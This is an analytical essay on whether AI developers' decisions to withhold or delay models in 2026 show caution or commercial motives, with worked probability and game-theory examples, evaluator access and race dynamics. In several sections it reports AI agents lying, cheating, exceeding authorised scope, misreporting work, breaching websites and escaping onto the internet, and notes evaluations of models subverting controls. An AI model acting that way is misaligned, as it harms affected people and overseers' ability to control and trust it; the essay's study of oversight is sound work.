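An unannounced decision to withhold a model earns no publicity, so it is strong evidence against the charge of advertising. An announcement is only weak evidence for the charge, because a cautious developer may need to make one. Anthropic could not have recruited more than 50 organisations to repair their software without telling them why, and the news would have spread. A better test is whether the developer publicised more than its precautions required. Software makers needed to know what kinds of flaws the model could find, but not how it compared with competitors on tests of general ability, which is information for customers and investors.

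Giving outsiders access to the evidence helps show whether the danger is invented. This is the best answer to Malik's complaint about stories that people receive without verifying, and Mythos Preview does much better on this point than GPT-2 did. The outsiders have to be free to publish a disappointing result, as the lead maintainer of curl was, because showing the model only to admirers doesn't test the developer's claims.

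A developer's sales during a restriction help to show whether it is making a sacrifice or selling an exclusive product. After the free period, Anthropic charged partners five times the price of its best public model. A company that wanted to sell scarcity would do that, but so might one whose model was expensive to run, and Anthropic has not published its costs. Its choice of partners may be more revealing. JPMorgan Chase is a valuable customer and a plausible target for hackers, but volunteers who maintain open-source software will never spend much. The larger the share of access that goes to people who need protection and can't pay for it, the harder it is to explain the restriction as salesmanship.

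The most important question is whether the developer would have withheld the model in silence, and nobody can observe that directly. The six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview don't settle it, because ordinary testing might take as long, and after the leak in March the company could no longer say nothing. The early Claude is the only case in which a developer kept quiet.

Safeguards offer a partial substitute, because a developer has to maintain them long after reporters have lost interest. When Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, it might have made its filters more precise, as it had said it would, or loosened them to please customers. Outside testers could find out by sending the same dangerous requests to the old and new versions. If the new filters stop as many as the old ones did, Anthropic has remained cautious when relaxing would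 have been easy and few people were watching.

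## The objection that the model could not have been launched anyway

A developer may also look cautious because it had nothing it could profitably launch. In the earlier worked example, observers learned nothing when a developer withheld such a capability-limited model, since a reckless developer would also have lost little by withholding it. This objection can apply even if the company sincerely fears its model and nobody exaggerates the danger or profits from the headlines.

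### Computing power and Mythos Preview

Every customer who uses a model occupies processors that the developer could have used for something else. Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that this gave the company a commercial reason to restrict it. Anthropic was short of computing power for its existing models, and opening Mythos to subscribers on flat-fee plans would have made the shortage much worse. Thompson saw a second commercial reason: restricting access makes it harder for competitors to train low-cost imitations on a model's answers. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

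A leaked Anthropic document seems to support the first reason. Smith reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Compute Needs Delay Release, 'Spud' Likely First* that the company wrote that Mythos had to become "much more efficient" before a general release. The article is a poor source, because it is labeled AI-generated and treats a model from 2024 as Anthropic's current one. But Anthropic's later prices are consistent with its claim. In June, Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5 than it had charged partners for Mythos Preview, which may mean that the newer model was cheaper to run.

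Within two days of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was citing a shortage of computing power as an argument against Anthropic in a memo to some of its investors, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts (data centres are measured by the electricity they draw) and Anthropic's at 1.4 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors, and it cited an earlier analysis by Thompson for the link between capacity and Mythos, so the memo doesn't independently confirm his argument. The totals also can't show whether Anthropic could have served Mythos, which depends on how many people would have used it and how much computing each of them needed.

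In late April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the US administration objected partly on security grounds and partly because it doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

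Amodei gave a longer answer in June, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed him for *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Anthropic had planned for its computing power to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of about eightyfold a year. He denied that the company had bought too little computing power and said a company with enough demand can always get more, though "It might just take a month or two." If so, a shortage could explain part of the fifteen weeks between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5, but probably not all of them. Amodei had an obvious interest in saying this, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

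Even a real shortage wouldn't necessarily have made a launch unprofitable, because a company can give its processors to whichever model earns more. Anthropic charged partners five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as it charged the public for Opus. Suppose that a processor earns $10 an hour running Opus, and that Mythos needs three times as much computing per token. The same processor would then produce a third as many tokens at five times the price, and earn

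$10 × 5/3 = $16.67 an hour.

If Mythos needed five times as much computing, the processor would earn $10 with either model, so a launch would add no revenue. Anthropic has not published the real ratio. It could have avoided the problem with flat-fee plans by selling Mythos only to customers who pay per token. The shortage therefore probably made a launch less valuable without ruling it out.

### When either reason would have been enough

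Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, thought both that Mythos was dangerous and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to release it widely. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) If either reason alone was enough to restrict the model, Anthropic's safety explanation was true, but a reckless company with the same shortage would have restricted it too.

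How much observers can still learn depends on how likely it is that the shortage alone would have prevented a launch. Call that probability c. Suppose again that half of all developers are cautious, that the cautious ones always withhold a dangerous model, and that the reckless ones withhold it only if they have to. The probability that a developer that withholds is cautious is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5c) = 1 / (1 + c).

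If there is no chance of a shortage (c = 0), observers can be sure that the developer is cautious. If c is 0.5, the probability that the developer is cautious falls to about 0.67, and if c is 1, it falls to 0.5, its starting value.

Proof that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the model would remove a reason to think the company cautious, but it wouldn't be a reason to think it reckless. Sceptics sometimes conclude from a shortage that Anthropic never cared about the danger, which doesn't follow. A shortage might count against the company's candour, though, because *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) notes that Anthropic described its motive as purely safety.

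### A model that misbehaves

OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, not because its abilities were weak. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model had looked likely to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

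Several experts commented the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies were willing to stop a release when safety tests fell short. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also thought OpenAI was right, but found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing its brakes sometimes fail.

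Baronchelli meant the comparison to support the decision, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of caution. A carmaker that sold such a car would face lawsuits, recalls and customer deaths, so even one that cared only about money would not sell it.

GPT-6.1 Astra fits the comparison only in part. A model that misreports its work harms the customer paying for it, so any company that wants to keep its customers will try to fix that. A model that exceeds its authority can also harm people who never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. This fault is also close to a selling point, because customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying that a developer has to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A less cautious company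 might have drawn the line elsewhere and advertised the model's persistence.

How badly the model failed also matters. Even a reckless company would withhold a model that was plainly unusable, but it would be tempted to launch one that narrowly missed a safety threshold. Jain's remark that the model didn't quite meet the bar suggests a narrow miss, which would make withholding it a better signal of caution. But OpenAI didn't publish enough for outsiders to judge. Barez pointed out that it had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and Baronchelli said that nobody outside the company could tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

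The timing gave OpenAI a selfish reason to be strict. Kobie listed the incidents it was dealing with that month: its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. If OpenAI had then released a model it knew was worse at respecting limits, and that model had caused another breach, the company would have struggled to defend itself in court. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, still thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit", partly because the decision was consistent with its recent pauses in training.

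OpenAI's treatment of the successor, GPT-6.2, is some evidence that the company was doing more than ordinary quality control. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, unfinished work and confusing answers. OpenAI believed some testers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the experience could be better. It therefore launched a model that annoyed some users within two months of withholding one that deceived users and overstepped. Stopping early also looks a lot like the laziness Jain had mentioned, so OpenAI may have given up some usefulness to keep the new model within bounds, though it hasn't said so.

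### Delays without a safety claim

Developers often postpone models for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed its largest model, Behemoth, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta lost little by withholding a disappointing model, and hardly anyone took the delay for caution. But outsiders knew the reason only because journalists had uncovered it. If Meta had announced that Behemoth was too dangerous to release, few people could have contradicted it.

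OpenAI gave both kinds of explanation for delaying a single model. In June 2025 Altman postponed the company's open-weight model, saying its researchers had made an unexpected advance that would be worth the wait. In July he postponed it again, this time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The Decoder reported that Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model "phenomenal" but said the standard for an open release was high because the model "can't be deprecated."

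OpenAI did not cite safety for the June delay, which makes its July explanation somewhat more believable, since a company using safety as a cover for unfinished work could have done so both times. Still, both explanations were flattering, because OpenAI claimed a breakthrough in June and presented itself as responsible in July. It also gave up little by delaying, since it planned to give the model away, as it had with GPT-2, and by July 2025 it had a large business selling other models.

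### Google's reputation

Google had working chatbots well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It announced one, LaMDA, in 2021 but let the public try it only in small, controlled tests. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google's executives had explained this to staff by saying that the company had more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. People relied on Google for correct answers, and chatbots often made things up. The executives' worry proved justified in February 2023, when an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

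Google's engineers may also have worried about harm to users, but the company's commercial interests were enough to explain the wait. A chatbot could embarrass Google and reduce the number of searches it could sell advertising on. Until ChatGPT succeeded, Google seemed to have far more to lose from a bad launch than to gain from being first.

When Anthropic held back the early Claude, it was still a small start-up with no popular product or advertising business to protect. Google was also holding back a chatbot, but it had a strong selfish reason to wait that Anthropic mostly lacked. Google's delay is therefore weaker evidence against Anthropic's account than it first appears.

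Concern for reputation can still do some good, since it leads a company to avoid harms that make headlines, such as a chatbot insulting a journalist. But it works poorly for harms that nobody traces back to the company, such as a chatbot helping a competent fraudster, which may never come to light.

### Holds that a government asked for

In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly did so at the US government's request. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also attributes the delay to officials' concerns about cybersecurity, and reports that the public launch would go ahead on 9 July. From outside, the restriction looked much like Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in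 April.

If officials asked for the restriction, it is mostly evidence of the officials' caution. OpenAI could perhaps have refused, since an executive order of 2 June asked developers only for voluntary safety testing in the 30 days before a release. But a company that needs the government's goodwill has reason to agree whatever it thinks of the danger, and officials had just shown that they could punish a developer that displeased them.

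The government's directive of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide by 1 July. A tally of the time Anthropic's models were off the market in 2026 should exclude these two and a half weeks, because Anthropic opposed the order.

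Thompson, in Stratechery, raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic fought a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic could answer that it objected to this restriction because it trusted Fable's safeguards. Its effort to get permission to sell the model also suggests that the company expected to make money from it. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic gave something up in April and May, when it chose to keep a similar model from the public.

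Even that restriction wasn't entirely Anthropic's choice. About a month after the White House objected in late April, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations. Officials may have caused some of that delay, but their objection can't explain Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold the model from the general public.

### Waiting as a business decision

A developer may prefer to wait even when nothing prevents it from launching. In finance, an option is the right to do something later without any obligation to do it. A company with a finished model holds something similar, which economists call a real option, and it uses up the option by launching. Some made-up numbers show why waiting can pay. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a launch goes well and earns 100, and a 30% chance that the model misbehaves and costs the company 150 in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.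 Launching today is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

If the company first spends a month on tests that reveal whether the model misbehaves, it can avoid launching a bad one. Even if the delay reduces the earnings from a good launch to 90, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, so a company that cared only about its own earnings would wait.

In *Real Option AI*, the economist Buhai (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why AI companies usually have long quiet periods broken by bursts of small updates and an occasional new generation of models. In Buhai's model, a company privately watches a measure of its technical and reputational standing, which drifts up and down at random. The company can pay for a cheap, reversible patch or a more expensive "pivot" that is harder to undo, such as a new base model. Its best plan is to do nothing while the measure stays between two thresholds, patch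 when it falls to the lower one, and pivot when it rises to the upper one.

The company also chooses how often to publish test results, and does best by going quiet for a short, announced period around the point of decision. Its payoff depends on its standing and on what the public believes about it, with no separate term for harm to other people. It still waits for long periods and goes silent before its biggest releases. Buhai proposes checking these predictions against companies' release notes and evaluation reports. If they hold, a purely commercial developer would also pause before a major launch, so observers need more evidence before they call such a pause caution.

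Waiting benefits a selfish company most when it can't undo a launch. If the company in the example could withdraw a misbehaving model quickly enough to lose only 20, launching today would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than the 63 from waiting. A delay is therefore better evidence of caution when the developer could easily have withdrawn the model. By this standard, OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model in 2025 was weak evidence. Clark's point that OpenAI could never retire the model was a good reason to test it first, but a company worried only about its own liability would have had just as good a reason.

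### Telling unwilling developers from unable ones

Whatever stops a developer from launching a model also affects what it does next. Once processors arrive, a company that was waiting for them behaves differently from one that is worried about misuse.

| Obstacle | What a developer that can't profitably launch tends to do | What a developer that chooses not to launch tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Limits how many people use the model, or how much, and opens it up as capacity grows | Limits what people can do with it, even after capacity grows |
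| Faults in the model | Holds back models that customers would reject | Holds back models that customers would buy but that endanger others |
| Reputation | Launches once a rival has made such products normal | Keeps waiting for as long as the danger is the same |
| Government pressure | Launches as soon as officials allow it | Holds back before officials ask, or for longer than they ask |

A developer can fit both columns of the table at once, and the signs can mislead. Anthropic released the early Claude after ChatGPT had made chatbots normal. That timing fits the reputation column, but Anthropic's stated fear of starting a race would have led to the same timing.

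The evidence is clearest for Mythos. Between April and June, Anthropic limited the model to a small number of partners, who could use it only for cybersecurity work. The limit on use suggests a fear of misuse, because a company that was merely short of processors would have no reason to care what its partners used the model for. But the small number of partners is consistent with either a fear of misuse or a shortage of processors. So is the launch of Fable 5, which came with both stronger safeguards and a lower price.

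Since June, a shortage of computing power has been a much less convincing explanation for the restricted release. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable and to vetted organisations as Mythos, and in June it charged the same price for both. It evidently has enough processors to run that model for anyone who pays, so a shortage can't explain why it still denies most customers the version with fewer safeguards.

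## What outsiders can check, and how rivals and governments respond

The case for reading a withheld model as a sign of caution rested on five premises, the last of which was that observers can check the other four. By late 2026, observers could draw on evaluators working inside the companies, government testers, employees who talk to reporters, and the documents companies file when they sell shares. Most of these sources can help confirm that a model exists and is dangerous. It is much harder to find anyone who knows what a launch would have earned and is free to say so.

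### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has had the closest look at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

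METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the public METR's conclusions, but it says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

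Even on these terms, an evaluator can notice when a company's public and private statements differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version of the same report, the company called it plausible that the factor did exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator could likewise check the stated reason for a delay by comparing the announcement with the company's internal documents.

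METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But METR's methods have depended on the developer being fairly honest. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

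Outside evaluators can be working with a company while one of its models is still secret. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That period overlapped with the first three weeks in which Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview. But a model that never launches may still escape public scrutiny. METR's list of publications includes pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but nothing on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI dropped.

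On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

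*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had held back a model because the company was short of processors, for example, Apollo might be unable to tell outsiders.

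Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access in September, but NPR judged the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot still improves on testing a finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Access to saved copies of the model from OpenAI's largest run should also help METR work out when training stopped and restarted. But all four projects concern how models behave and the safeguards around them, not what a delay costs OpenAI.

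### Government testers, staff and securities filings

If the developer provides access, a government laboratory can test a withheld model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Testing helps establish how dangerous the model is, but the testers have no reason to examine the company's accounts or motives. In the United States, testing before release is voluntary, so a developer can decline to submit a model it doesn't want examined.

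Employees know more than outsiders about their companies' motives. The more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills described companies that had struggled to make their strongest models safe enough for the public. Several thought their executives were out of touch with the risks, so they were unlikely to be promoting their companies. Their accounts make it more likely that safety is a real reason for holding models back. But readers can't tell how much each person had seen or which model they meant, and employees who disagree with their employer may be more willing to talk than those who don't. The companies' official replies added little. A reckless company could also say, as an Anthropic spokesperson did, that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

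Filings are the best source of financial information. A company that sells shares to the American public has to publish audited accounts, and investors can sue over false statements that matter to the share price. Securities law also covers what executives say elsewhere, so Amodei took some legal risk when he announced the training delay 11 days after Anthropic's listing, and inventing dates would have added to that risk. However, accounts give totals for the whole company, so nobody can use them to work out the sales lost on one model. Vague statements and opinions are also hard to sue over, and a claim such as "we held it back for safety" is difficult to disprove. OpenAI was still a private company during its pauses in August and September, so it did not have to file such accounts.

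| Source | Was there a working model? | Would a launch have paid? | Was safety the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes | Outside their usual brief | Partly, from documents and interviews |
| Government testers | Yes, if the developer submits it | No | They can confirm only the danger |
| Staff who speak to reporters | Yes, usually anonymously | Sometimes | Yes, but readers can't check |
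| Securities filings | Rarely | Only company-wide totals | Only what the company chooses to state |

The remaining premise is that a less cautious developer would have launched. Access to the company can't settle this, because it concerns what a different developer would have done. The closest substitute is to watch what other developers do with similar models.

### Why a rival may doubt a true warning

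Rivals have technical staff who can judge a warning, but they have reason to distrust it because a company gains if its competitors slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has an early warning system that gives it private evidence about danger. It then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab its evidence. A lab that receives alarming evidence has to judge whether the other lab exaggerated it.

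The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs fear losing their place in the race and so require too high a level of risk before they act, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second is that a lab can destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe.

An example with invented numbers, not the paper's, shows how both can happen. Suppose a lab loses 10 by running a safety project, which averts a disaster that would lose it 100. If it runs the project while its rival does not, it also loses 30 by falling behind. Assume that getting ahead brings no gain. If the rival is running the project too, the lab should join in when the chance of disaster is above 10/100, or 10%. If the rival isn't, the chance has to be above 40/100, or 40%. Between 10% and 40%, each lab does whatever the other is already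 doing. Two labs that have been racing will therefore ignore a 30% risk, even though the same evidence would keep two cautious labs cautious. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

Now add suspicion. Both labs start by putting the danger at 5%. A test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. If one lab runs a single test and reports an alarm, a trusting rival should put the danger at

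(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30.

But the rival may suspect that the lab ran ten tests and showed it only an alarming one. Ten tests would produce at least one alarm 65% of the time even without any danger (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and almost always with it. The rival's estimate then falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.65) = 0.07.

That is below even the 10% at which a joint project would pay, and the sender may have been telling the truth all along.

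The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself, presumably because an exaggeration would soon be exposed. A lab that is far ahead can therefore give the earliest warning but is the least likely to be believed. Anthropic was better placed in April 2026 because OpenAI was only a few months behind it in hacking ability and could soon check the claims about Mythos Preview against its own models.

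A rival that believes a warning may still respond by speeding up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models labs that can publish only evidence others can verify, so every warning is true. In the model, defenders use the evidence to reduce the danger. But a lab that has found a dangerous capability is also more likely to be technically advanced, which gives its rival a reason to bring forward its own research. Advanced labs lose the most when a rival speeds up to catch them, so they withhold warnings more often.

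Ding's formula for how often a rival speeds up after a warning can be worked through with small numbers. Let 60% of the labs that find a danger be advanced, and let the rival speed up only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least 50%. Being chased costs an advanced lab 4 and any other lab 2. A warning is worth 3 to the lab that gives it, before the costs of checking and publishing, which vary from lab to lab. The rival then speeds up with probability

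3 / (4 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 2) / 0.1) = 3/8, or 37.5%.

If a government or an admiring public raises the reward for warning from 3 to 4, the probability rises to 4/8, or 50%. Labs give more warnings, and rivals chase a larger share of them. Half of the warnings come from advanced labs either way, so someone who studied only the warnings would miss the change. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if the lab warns only to prevent one. Outside rewards remove that guarantee, which is a reason to be careful about praising companies that announce dangerous models.

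### When a promise to wait holds

A mutual promise might slow rival companies even if one company's warning can't. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies that each choose when to release a model. The model becomes better and safer the longer it stays in development, but the company that releases first gets the larger share of the market. In Qi's main example, the first mover gets 70%, and both companies release at time 0.38 because they fear coming second. A company without competitors would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64.

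In Qi's model, if both companies promise to wait but nobody can see or punish a breach, the promises have no effect and both still release at 0.38. If a breach is visible and brings a penalty, both can wait until 2.40. Qi's measure of social welfare then rises from −0.587 to 0.702, almost the maximum of 0.705. A larger first-mover advantage makes such an agreement harder to maintain. Qi cites Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February as confirmation that competition undoes voluntary promises.

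The assumption that more development makes a model safer fits GPT-6.1 Astra, which had faults to fix, but not Mythos Preview, which was dangerous because of its capabilities. Qi also considers companies that publish a research paper long before the product. In Qi's model, only a company with a strong AI model can afford to do this, so rivals learn that the AI model is strong but not whether the company is cautious. A rival reading Anthropic's long system card for Mythos Preview could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion.

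It also matters how quickly a breach is discovered. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies agree to develop AI at a fraction g of full speed, and one cheats for a time L before the other finds out. The cheater gains a lead of L × (1 − g). If they agreed to half speed and detection takes four months, the lead is two months. If they agreed to stop completely, the lead equals the whole period of cheating. OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had restarted training in October, so a competitor that had stopped alongside it and relied on its announcements would have fallen 22 days behind.

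Evaluators such as METR could shorten that gap by reporting restarts promptly. But if the companies consider the danger low enough, even immediate detection would not keep them to a slower pace, and a race remains possible in the model however quickly cheating is detected.

### What rivals did in 2026

| Decision | What other developers did next |
|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | OpenAI restricted a hacking model of its own, but also launched GPT-5.5 publicly |
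| OpenAI slows Astra (August) | Anthropic, Google and Meta updated their leading models in the week Astra launched |
| OpenAI stops training and drops GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had a replacement |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (30 November) | OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI the same day |

OpenAI partly imitated Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview and partly dismissed it. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defenders with fewer restrictions on security work, and limited who could use it. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards sufficient for releasing its current models broadly, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, which summarises a Wired report. Ding recounts that Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

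The resemblance between the two restricted releases doesn't show that OpenAI believed Anthropic was cautious, because OpenAI had its own reasons to restrict its model. It had made the model more willing to help with hacking, and it wanted security customers. It had also started its programme of vetted access for security work in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. In September, OpenAI let businesses use Astra first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, which Ruberry compared to the Mythos release. Even if OpenAI copied Anthropic's approach, it could have considered it a sensible way to release a dangerous model and still thought that Anthropic was showing off.

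The launches in the table also don't prove that anyone exploited a rival's delay. Companies plan launches months ahead, and Anthropic might have released Fable 5.2 in November whatever OpenAI did. Writing about April, Ding similarly notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule. The evidence that companies react to each other's progress is stronger. OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In December 2025, Altman declared a "Code Red" and moved staff and money after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests.

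Access for evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another's terms. Altman made his September pledge within weeks of Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz writes that he was responding to it. When OpenAI announced the narrower pilot two months later, it described the pilot as meeting commitments under an agreement with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI therefore had a political reason to grant access as well as a competitive one. It has so far granted less access than Altman pledged.

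Leaders of both companies have also called for a general slowdown. On 9 September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described these appeals. The day before, OpenAI had revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Lotz, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence on the same day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay. They had also delayed training in September, but a company gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying training.

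A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not do so on its own. In the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs get through the "takeoff", the period of very fast AI progress, in 18 months. A common rule on how much of their resources they put into research would stretch this to 69 months. Restraint by one lab doesn't slow the race at all, because the others gain as much from speeding up as before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain, and that a lab confident of being safer than its rivals might speed up. So a developer that carries on after a competitor's pause may still have believed the competitor's explanation for pausing.

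A rival that trusted a competitor's caution would probably take a risk of its own in return, without waiting for an accident to force it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed a break-in, a warning from its own tests and a model's escape onto the internet, and those events could explain them without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's November delay looks more like a reply to OpenAI, since it came two months after OpenAI's second pause and no incident prompted it. But Amodei had been arguing for slower progress since September, and the timing alone can't show whether OpenAI's conduct influenced him.

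Governments have responded more to the models' abilities than to the companies' restraint, and neither the US nor China appears to have trusted a developer more because it withheld a model. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Ruberry reported that Mythos's capabilities had brought regulatory scrutiny, and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on the day Astra launched. That same day, two American lawmakers introduced a bill, which Ruberry called largely symbolic, to pause AI development. Since 2023, China has required companies to get approval before offering generative AI to the public, however cautious they seem.

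### Making a future delay more credible

A developer could remove some of the doubt by naming in advance the test a model must pass before launch, who will judge the result, and what happens if the model fails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes common danger levels for the industry, including a minimum for hacking and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Common levels would make it harder for each company to choose a convenient one. The data are still poor, especially on biological weapons, and a company can argue about a result near a threshold, as the dispute over Anthropic's factor of 2 showed. If a rule were strict enough to bind reckless companies, compliance would be weaker evidence that a developer is cautious.

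Qi finds that waiting periods fixed by law can also make released models worse if developers have to stop improving a model once they announce it. Companies then announce earlier, when the model is less finished, to keep their place in the queue. This problem disappears if developers can keep working on the model during the wait.

A company could also publish what it expects a delay to cost, including lost sales, idle processors and staff moved to other work. It would have to publish the estimate when it decides to delay, before hindsight changes the figures. An auditor could check the computing and staff time fairly easily. The sales forecast is harder to check, and a company that wanted credit for its restraint would be tempted to inflate it. But if the forecast is honest and runs to billions, competitors learn from it how good the model is.

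Outside evaluators could check when a pause began and ended, whether the AI model worked, and whether internal documents give the same reason as the announcement. None of this would require publishing technical secrets, but giving each outsider access creates another way for secrets to get out. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Transparency can also delay a slowdown. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a model in which faster detection at first tempts each company to wait until it can see that its rival has stopped. In that model, stopping first becomes safe again only when detection becomes very fast.

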